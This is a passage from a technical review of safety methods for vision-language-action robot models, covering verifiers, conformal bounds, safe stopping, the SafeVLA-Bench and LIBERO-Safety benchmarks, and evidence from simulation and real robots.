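All of these tests took place in simulation, and "unsafe" almost always meant excessive force. The researchers set each task's force limit slightly above what expert demonstrations normally required, because a single limit of 50 newtons would have classified 92 per cent of the expert demonstrations of the butter task as unsafe. The butter task's limit was 260 newtons, about the weight of 26 kilograms, which may be reasonable for simulated butter but not for a child's fingers.

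### Trying again or asking for help

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) has the VLA generate another action when the first is bad. A verifier scores each group of five actions before the robot executes it. The verifier learned from a reinforcement learning critic, a network that estimates how well things are likely to go from a given state. To teach the verifier about actions whose harm comes later, Sun and colleagues penalise groups that came shortly before a collision or a dropped object. A group that ended three steps before the accident gets 37 per cent of the full penalty, and one that ended six steps before gets 14 per cent.

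On separate test data, the verifier passed 2 per cent of the invalid actions and rejected 4.9 per cent of the valid ones. The average success rate in simulated tasks rose from 30.79 to 37.62 per cent. Picking randomly among several candidates brought no consistent gain, so the improvement came from the verifier's selection and not from the extra candidates.

The 2 per cent is a test result, not a statistical bound on future errors. The critic also supplied the labels, so if it underestimates a danger, the verifier will tend to do the same and the test won't reveal the mistake. Checking and retrying raised the average computing time per step from 0.61 to 1.10 seconds, so the scene has more time to change before the robot acts.

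The verifier can't make the robot abstain, either. After five rejected attempts, the robot executes the candidate with the best predicted outcome. It also executes its first 20 steps unchecked. A robot that starts next to a child could therefore make a dangerous movement before the verifier switches on, or later if all five candidates are dangerous.

*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) lets the robot respond to uncertainty in two other ways, by asking a question or requesting a correction. The system samples ten possible movements, and a video model predicts the outcome of each. A vision-language model describes the predicted outcomes in words. A second vision-language model then gives a probability to each option in a multiple-choice question made up of these descriptions and "none of the above".

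Conformal prediction decides which options to keep. Each calibration case is a whole task, and its score is 1 minus the lowest probability that the model gave to any correct option at any stage. With 80 cases and an allowed error rate of 15 per cent, the threshold is the 69th smallest score. If that score were 0.8, the system would keep every option with a probability of at least 0.2.

Suppose a parent says "put the pan down", and the model gives 0.5 to the table, 0.4 to the worktop and 0.1 to "none of the above". The table and the worktop remain, so the robot asks which one the parent meant. If only the table remained, it would act. If only "none of the above" remained, it would ask a person to correct its movement and use the correction for further training.

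Scoring whole tasks is useful because small error rates on individual decisions add up over a task, as they do when a rule is enforced one step at a time.

Yuan and colleagues tested the system with diffusion policies, not a VLA. A physical arm had to put a cup in one of two bins, following 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. It succeeded on 17 of the clear instructions. On the ambiguous ones, it succeeded 13 times, rightly asked for help five times, and acted wrongly twice. A similar system without calibration succeeded on 10 of the ambiguous instructions and acted wrongly on eight. After training on human corrections, the calibrated system succeeded in 34 of the 40 trials.

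The set is guaranteed to contain the correct options, provided the predicted videos and their descriptions are accurate. If the video model doesn't show water spilling over the rim of the pan, an option that scalds the child could look correct. The test and calibration instructions came from the same list. This makes exchangeability plausible in the experiment, but the results don't show how the system would handle a new kind of request.

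### Why a new task can void the bound

Suppose developers have calibrated a risk score on 99 runs of carrying pans, and the family now asks the robot to drain pasta. The new run is not exchangeable with the old ones because it would stand out among them, so its score is no longer equally likely to take each place in the ranking. Steam in the images might raise the risk scores so much that half of all safe runs set off the alarm. Or, if the predictor wasn't trained on images of steam, it might give a low score to a movement that sends steam into the child's face. Developers can't tell from the 99 old scores which of these will happen.

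*SAFE* had this problem. It was calibrated on familiar tasks and tested on new ones, and its false alarms exceeded the chosen rate in three of five test settings. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) bounds both false alarms and the share of failures detected in time. When its procedure certified a threshold, both bounds held in every run on familiar tasks. On new tasks, the false alarm bound held in 40 to 86 per cent of runs and the detection bound in 57 to 90 per cent.

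This procedure can return no threshold when the calibration data don't support the requested error rates. That is better than false assurance, but the procedure relies on the calibration data, so it can't detect that the next task will be different.

Several corrections exist, and each needs some information about the new conditions. *ENCP* (2026), a study of robots that navigate by verbal directions, cites methods for three situations:

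- If only the mix of scenes changes, developers can give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new scenes. For example, if dim kitchens are three times as common in use as in calibration, each dim case counts three times. This fails if the calibration data contain no steam at all, because no weight can make up for missing cases.
- If the cases aren't exchangeable but the difference is small, a weaker guarantee may still hold. Its error rate can exceed the budget by an amount that depends on the size of the difference, which is usually unknown for a new task.
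- If the robot learns afterwards whether it was right, it can adjust the threshold after each error. This controls the average error rate over a long period, but the robot needs errors to learn from, and in this case an error may be a burn.

*SAFECAST* (2026) extends *SAFE* by adding altered images and instructions to both training and calibration. *VLA-Scope* (2026) instead uses the first image and the instruction to estimate what kind of unfamiliar situation the robot is in, then predicts failure from that estimate. Both depend on developers having anticipated the kind of change that occurs.

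The most direct correction is to calibrate again on the new task. For a 5 per cent limit, this would take at least 19 runs of draining pasta. Developers could do these safely with cold water in an empty kitchen, but those runs wouldn't be exchangeable with runs that use boiling water beside a child.

### Stopping with a pan of hot water

A robot that abstains still has to do something, such as stop, and a bound on executed actions doesn't count any harm that results. BOKBO's robot abstained in 22 per cent of decisions, and 2.7 per cent of its executed actions were unsafe. If stopping were dangerous one time in ten, about 2.1 per cent of all decisions would lead to an unsafe action and another 2.2 per cent to a dangerous stop. Abstaining would then cause about half of the dangerous outcomes, but the reported rate would still be 2.7 per cent.

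*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, describes three categories of stop in the industrial standard IEC 60204-1. Category 0 cuts the power immediately, category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, and category 2 keeps the power on after a controlled stop. An arm that loses power may sag and tip the pan unless its brakes hold. A category 2 stop could keep the pan level, but if the pan had already tipped, the arm would hold it at that angle. The survey notes a similar risk for legged robots, which may fall if they freeze in mid-stride.

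When a robot detects a hazard, retreating can be better than holding still. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026), holding still lowered task success by 28 to 30 percentage points compared with retreating, without measurably reducing the hazard rate. But in a kitchen, a retreating robot could carry the pan over a second child behind it.

A robot therefore needs to estimate whether it can stop safely before it has to. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) studies how to learn which states allow a successful emergency stop. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026), the robot tries to stop upright only if all of its most recent estimates indicate that it can. Otherwise it switches to a mode that damps its joints as it falls. This may protect the robot, but falling would be dangerous if it were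 carrying a pan of boiling water. A monitor for that robot would also have to predict whether the water will stay in the pan.

*Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) proposes a sequence of responses for when no action passes the safety check. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to an earlier state, then searches for a new plan, and finally asks a person to take control. The safe stop relies on a braking movement that developers have verified in advance for every state the robot will operate in. For a robot that has started to pour, leveling the pan may be a better first step than braking. The paper also recommends reporting both the robot's collision rate and how often it uses each response.

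## Which safety gains hold on new physical tasks?

Researchers who propose a safety method often test it on scenes they designed themselves. The SafeVLA team built Safety-CHORES, for example, and the *VLSA* team built SafeLIBERO. A method may suit its makers' test in ways they don't notice, so benchmarks from other groups are a useful check. Two of these, SafeVLA-Bench and LIBERO-Safety, appeared in 2026, but their makers tested ordinary VLAs, not SafeVLA, ShieldVLA or the safety filters. The results are therefore better evidence of how large the problem is than of how well any method solves it.

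### How a high success rate hides unsafe runs

Fan and colleagues built SafeVLA-Bench (a separate project from SafeVLA) on LIBERO's tabletop tasks and RoboCasa-365's kitchen tasks. They wrote its eight limits in signal temporal logic. Three of the limits cap contact forces at 200 newtons. The others cover how far the robot shifts objects it had no reason to move, how far it tilts what it is holding, whether its grip slips, how hard its joints strain and whether the arm hits itself. A limit applies only if it doesn't conflict with the task. For example, the tilt limit doesn't apply when the robot puts a bottle in a wine rack, because it has to tilt the bottle.

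Each violation also gets a severity score:

$$d=\min\Big(1,\ \frac{\max(0,-\rho)}{|s-\tau|}\Big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the limit, $s$ is the level Fan and colleagues treat as severe (usually twice the limit), and $\rho$ is the robustness score, which is negative when the run breaks the limit. The worst violation determines the score for the whole run. With a limit of 200 newtons and a severe level of 400, a contact of 201 newtons scores 0.005 and an impact of 500 newtons scores 1.

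The researchers tested 24 already released models, 18 on tabletop tasks and nine in kitchens, with three tested in both. Results from two of the kitchen models, GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 and Xiaomi-Robotics-1, show how a success rate can mislead. Each model attempted the same 900 episodes. The table gives the share of episodes with each outcome, calculated from the published rates.

| Outcome | GigaWorld-Policy-0.1 | Xiaomi-Robotics-1 |
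|---|---|---|
| Safe success | 23.1% | 44.2% |
| Unsafe success | 20.0% | 37.7% |
| Safe failure | 28.9% | 5.9% |
| Unsafe failure | 28.0% | 12.2% |

Xiaomi's model succeeded in 81.9 per cent of episodes and GigaWorld's in 43.1 per cent, but both broke a limit in about half of their episodes. Most of GigaWorld's violations happened in failed episodes, which a developer would probably investigate anyway, while three-quarters of Xiaomi's happened in episodes that counted as successes. About 46 per cent of each model's successes were unsafe, but Xiaomi's model is still the more useful of the two because it finished safely almost twice as often.

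These percentages depend heavily on the limits. When Fan and colleagues relaxed them all, to 500 newtons of force, 50 millimetres of displacement and 30 degrees of tilt, the share of successful runs counted as unsafe fell from 46 to 19 per cent in kitchens and from about 20 to 2 per cent on tabletops. Of the force violations, 64 per cent on tabletops and 30 per cent in kitchens lasted less than a tenth of a second. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful run by every model broke a limit, so the limits may be too strict for that task.

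The ranking of the models is somewhat more reliable. Under moderate changes to the limits, the best model stayed the same in 72 of 90 comparisons. The more informative figure is 39 of 57, which excludes the 33 comparisons where the change affected no model's score.

The researchers also used their safety scores for training. They ran $\pi_{0.5}$ eight times from each of 200 starting positions and found 607 pairs of successful episodes in which one was safe and the other wasn't. They trained the model to prefer the safe episode in each pair. On starting positions it hadn't trained on, the share of safe episodes rose from 85.0 to 90.8 per cent, averaged over three training runs, while the success rate fell from 99.5 to 98.7 per cent. This is good evidence that the gain carries over to new starting positions. But the test used the same ten tasks, and nearly all the unsafe successes involved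 pushing a nearby object more than five millimetres, so the model may have learned little about other hazards.

### Unfamiliar obstacles and hands

*LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of novelty. Its program generated 7,603 different scenes by varying the objects, layout, lighting, camera position and movement of obstacles. These include 462 combinations of a human hand and an object it is holding. The benchmark's 75 tasks are spread over five suites and three levels of difficulty. Four suites concern movement, and the fifth concerns dangerous instructions.

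To make demonstrations, a person marks a few key positions for the gripper relative to an object, such as a grip on a pan's handle. A motion planner called CuRobo, which is given the location of every object, then connects these positions with a collision-free path. If the pan moves, the marked positions move with it, so one set of marks can produce hundreds of demonstrations. Marking takes 1.8 minutes per task, compared with 7.4 minutes for steering the robot by hand. The researchers generated 500 candidates for each of 40 tasks and checked them by eye, which left 19,664 collision-free demonstrations.

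They trained eight VLAs on these demonstrations but withheld the hardest level. Any safety violation ends a run and counts as a failure, so every successful run is also safe. The table compares two of the models on the easiest and hardest levels.

| Suite | What is new at the hardest level | $\pi_{0.5}$, easiest → hardest | OpenVLA-OFT, easiest → hardest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasping an object by a safe part | Unfamiliar orientations | 78.7% → 35.3% | 50.0% → 1.3% |
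| Working with a simulated person | Reworded instructions | 84.7% → 83.3% | 68.0% → 68.7% |
| Avoiding clutter on a table | Unfamiliar obstacles | 58.0% → 56.7% | 65.3% → 40.0% |
| Avoiding a hand that holds something | Unfamiliar objects and hand postures | 55.3% → 51.3% | 61.3% → 42.7% |

OpenVLA-OFT did better than $\pi_{0.5}$ at avoiding familiar obstacles but worse at avoiding unfamiliar ones, so a developer who tested only familiar scenes would have chosen the wrong model for a new setting. Rewording the instructions made little difference to either model, but both did much worse when the objects to be grasped were rotated.

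Most failures did not involve a collision. In the easiest clutter tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ collided in only 2.7 per cent of runs but succeeded in only 58 per cent. Cui and colleagues found that robots often stopped, wavered until time ran out, or bent the arm into a position it couldn't easily leave. In other runs, they moved smoothly and without collision to the wrong object, such as a bowl that looked like the one in the instruction. The tasks were mostly feasible, since CuRobo completed 87 per cent of the hardest hand-avoidance runs without a collision.

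The researchers conclude that more demonstrations improve both success and safety. With 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50, $\pi_{0.5}$'s success rate on the hardest hand-avoidance tasks rose from 48.9 to 51.3 per cent, and its collision rate fell from 12.7 to 10.0 per cent. But each rate comes from about 150 test runs, so the drop in collision rate amounts to about four fewer collisions. The success rate also varied more between training runs than it rose with the extra demonstrations.

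They also found that moving the objects to new positions raised the collision rate from 2.7 to 6.3 per cent, while success barely changed, from 58.0 to 56.3 per cent. The number of collisions is again small, but the increase fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that layout changes are especially bad for safety. More encouragingly, when the researchers removed all the obstacles from the table, $\pi_{0.5}$ took a direct route to its target instead of repeating the detours in its demonstrations. This suggests that it had learned to respond to obstacles. They give an example but don't report how often this happened.

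Cui and colleagues tested two vision-language models, RoboBrain2.0 and RynnBrain-CoP, on the suite of dangerous instructions. Each model looked at a picture and judged whether an instruction was safe to carry out. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80 per cent of openly malicious instructions but only 20 per cent of the subtlest ones, while RynnBrain-CoP refused 56 and 36 per cent respectively. The researchers credit explicit reasoning for RynnBrain-CoP's better results on harder instructions, but the two models differ in other ways. *What Language Does and What the Evidence Supports* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 papers on robots and other embodied agents, points out that crediting one component with an improvement requires a comparison that isolates it. The refusal score also covers only hazardous instructions, so a model that refused everything would score 100 per cent.

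### The seven families side by side

Developers tested some methods under more novel conditions than others. The table lists the main tests for each family of methods and the assumption most likely to fail first on a new task.

| Family | Kind of novelty tested | Simulation or real robot | Result | Assumption that fails first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated values (robot constitutions) | Hazards from injury reports, judged with rules written from pictures | Neither; models answered questions | Agreement with people rose from 89.7% to 94.7% | A correct answer leads to a safe movement |
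| Preserved representations (Anchor-Align) | New colours, objects, positions and surroundings | Both | More tasks completed; safety not measured | Knowledge about harm affects the movement |
| Cost limits (SafeVLA, SafeDojo) | New colours, light and materials; new obstacle positions | Mostly simulation; SafeDojo also had 50 physical attempts | SafeVLA's cost stayed well below its rival's but probably exceeded the limit in recoloured houses | The training scenes contained the hazard |
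| Reachability training (ShieldVLA) | New colours and light | Simulation | Lower cost than SafeVLA, though cost rose by half in one environment | The critic learned to recognise the danger |
| Barrier filters (*VLSA*, Wilkinson and colleagues, Agarwal) | Added obstacles and moving hazards | Mostly simulation; Agarwal also counted 32 physical runs | Far fewer collisions, sometimes with fewer tasks completed | The system has found every hazard and located it accurately |
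| Temporal rules (Yüksel and Aksaray, Logic-VLA) | New rules for familiar tasks | Simulation | No violations when enforced; 82% compliance when learned | The map and predicted movements are correct, or the network applies the rule |
| Statistical bounds (BOKBO, *SAFE*) | Tasks left out of training | Simulation; *SAFE* also used a real arm | Error rates often exceeded the chosen limit | New runs resemble the calibration runs |

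Statistical bounds look weakest in this table partly because they faced the hardest tests, on whole tasks left out of training. SafeVLA and ShieldVLA mostly changed colours and lighting in their tests. Those tests don't show whether SafeVLA would still limit unsafe behaviour on a new task such as draining pasta, and it might do worse than the statistical methods did.

Barrier filters have the best evidence for physical safety in unfamiliar scenes. In the SafeLIBERO tests, they prevented most collisions by a VLA that had trained on similar tasks without the obstacles. But these tests added only solid objects, so they don't cover hazards such as steam or spilled water.

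### Are the comparisons fair?

Studies define success and harm in different ways. $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 96.6 per cent of tabletop runs in SafeVLA-Bench, but in only 58 per cent of runs on LIBERO-Safety's easiest clutter tasks. The tasks differ, and so do the definitions of success, because SafeVLA-Bench counts a run as successful even if it includes a violation. If Fan and colleagues had counted only safe successes, their figure would be 75.2 per cent. For harm, SafeVLA adds up violations, while the filter studies record whether any collision occurred. Fan and colleagues describe another benchmark, OopsieVerse, that gives each object a health score out of 100 and requires every object to stay above 95.

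Some comparisons also give one side more information. English and colleagues' method used exact obstacle positions, while the VLSA filter relied on cameras. They also probably copied the filter's published figures instead of running it again. Even with exact positions, their method did worse on one task with a nearby obstacle, where it avoided collisions in 46 per cent of runs, compared with 78 per cent for the VLSA filter.

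Wilkinson and colleagues reran the VLSA filter using the original code. They gave it the correct name of each obstacle, adjusted the definition of success, ran every controller at 100 commands a second and changed how they detected collisions. The filter avoided collisions in 73.0 per cent of episodes and completed the task in 68.1 per cent, compared with 68.9 and 67.5 per cent in the original test. The result therefore held up well when a rival team tested it.

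The success rate without the filter changed more. On its own, $\pi_{0.5}$ completed 49.1 per cent of tasks in the re-run, compared with 57.8 per cent in the original tests. The filter therefore appeared to raise task success by 19 points in the re-run and by 10 in the original tests, even though the success rate with the filter was almost the same in both. Four things changed between the two studies, so it is impossible to tell which was responsible.

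Which filter had more safe successes depended on how a collision was defined. The simulator detects contact using simplified shapes, which can touch while the visible objects are still apart. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore left out contacts in which the visible shapes didn't overlap and the obstacle didn't move. By this measure, the VLSA filter had slightly more safe successes than theirs, 54.4 per cent to 52.1. Under the original rule, which counted any obstacle that moved more than a millimetre, their filter had more. Neither lead is large enough to rule out chance, and they deserve credit for choosing the rule that favoured the VLSA filter. Their filter had a much lower collision rate under both rules.

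A team also knows its own method best and can tune it more carefully than the others. SafeDojo's multiplier and ShieldVLA's safety threshold both needed tuning. Independent teams could avoid this bias by giving every method the same time limit, sensors and amount of tuning. Li and colleagues list standardised evaluation among the field's open problems.

### From simulation to real robots

Many of these studies also share a simulator, MuJoCo, which LIBERO, SafeLIBERO and RoboCasa all use. If MuJoCo models contact incorrectly, they may all make the same mistake, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks. Fan and colleagues note that MuJoCo smooths out brief, hard impacts, which are often what breaks a glass or bruises a hand. Success in a simulator can show that a robot respects the modelled constraints, but as Guo and colleagues argue, it can't establish that the robot is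 reliable in the real world.

Measurement is a difficulty as well as realism. A simulator provides every force and position, but a real robot needs sensors to measure them. Fan and colleagues examined nine signals behind their eight limits and found that a typical robot could supply only three without extra work. Five would need careful calibration. The last, how far the robot has pushed other objects, would need external cameras or markers. Even then, some events would be hard to detect. If the pan nudges a jug and the jug hits a glass, no force sensor on the robot can measure the second impact.

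The same researchers also tested a low-cost arm, the SO-101, which had no force sensors. They trained SmolVLA on 200 demonstrations of putting packaged food in a box, ran it 40 times and watched the videos for two kinds of violation, disturbing other objects and losing grip. The arm succeeded 26 times, but in four of those successes the package slipped or fell too early and still ended up in the box. This confirms that unsafe successes happen outside simulation, but the sample is so small that their true share of successes could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 34 per cent. Only one researcher labelled each video, and no one else checked the labels.

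Evidence that safety methods work on physical robots is similarly limited. Among the barrier filters, only Agarwal's has counts from a physical arm. Its 16 filtered runs were too few to rule out a true contact rate of 17 per cent, even if none had involved contact. SafeDojo's 50 attempts per method are more informative, but the obstacle was always a box.

The largest gap in the evidence is how robots behave around people. LIBERO-Safety includes hands and simulated people, which improves on tests that use only objects such as milk cartons and bowls. But Cui and colleagues acknowledge that a simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable human behaviour. For example, a child may reach for a pan because the robot is moving it, while a simulated hand follows the path its designers gave it.

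### Repeating and combining the methods

Some safety results, including those for the VLSA filter and SafeVLA, have held up when other teams repeated them. ShieldVLA measured SafeVLA's average cost at 1.8 for finding an object and 9.0 for fetching it, close to the 1.9 and 8.1 reported in the SafeVLA paper. If the ShieldVLA team used SafeVLA's original trained weights, this confirms the measurements but doesn't show that another team could train an equally safe robot. Both studies also used the same simulated household tasks.

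Combining methods matters because the families fail for different reasons. SafeVLA and SafeDojo recommend combining training with runtime protection, but they tested their networks without that protection. A fair test of the combination would run the same new tasks under four conditions: neither method, safety training alone, a runtime filter alone, and both.

The benefit of combining safety training with a filter would depend on whether they miss the same hazards. Suppose an ordinary VLA collides in each of 100 difficult runs, and either method alone would prevent 70 of the collisions. If the filter also stopped 70 per cent of the collisions that remained after training, nine would be left. But if both methods failed in mostly the same runs, for example because an obstacle was partly hidden, close to 30 would remain and adding the filter would prevent almost no further collisions.

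The methods could also affect each other. A safety-trained VLA might need fewer of the corrections that push the arm into unfamiliar positions, or it might perform just as badly as an ordinary VLA after a correction. Testing the combination with a pan of cold water, and a mannequin in place of the child, would show which happens, without putting anyone at risk.
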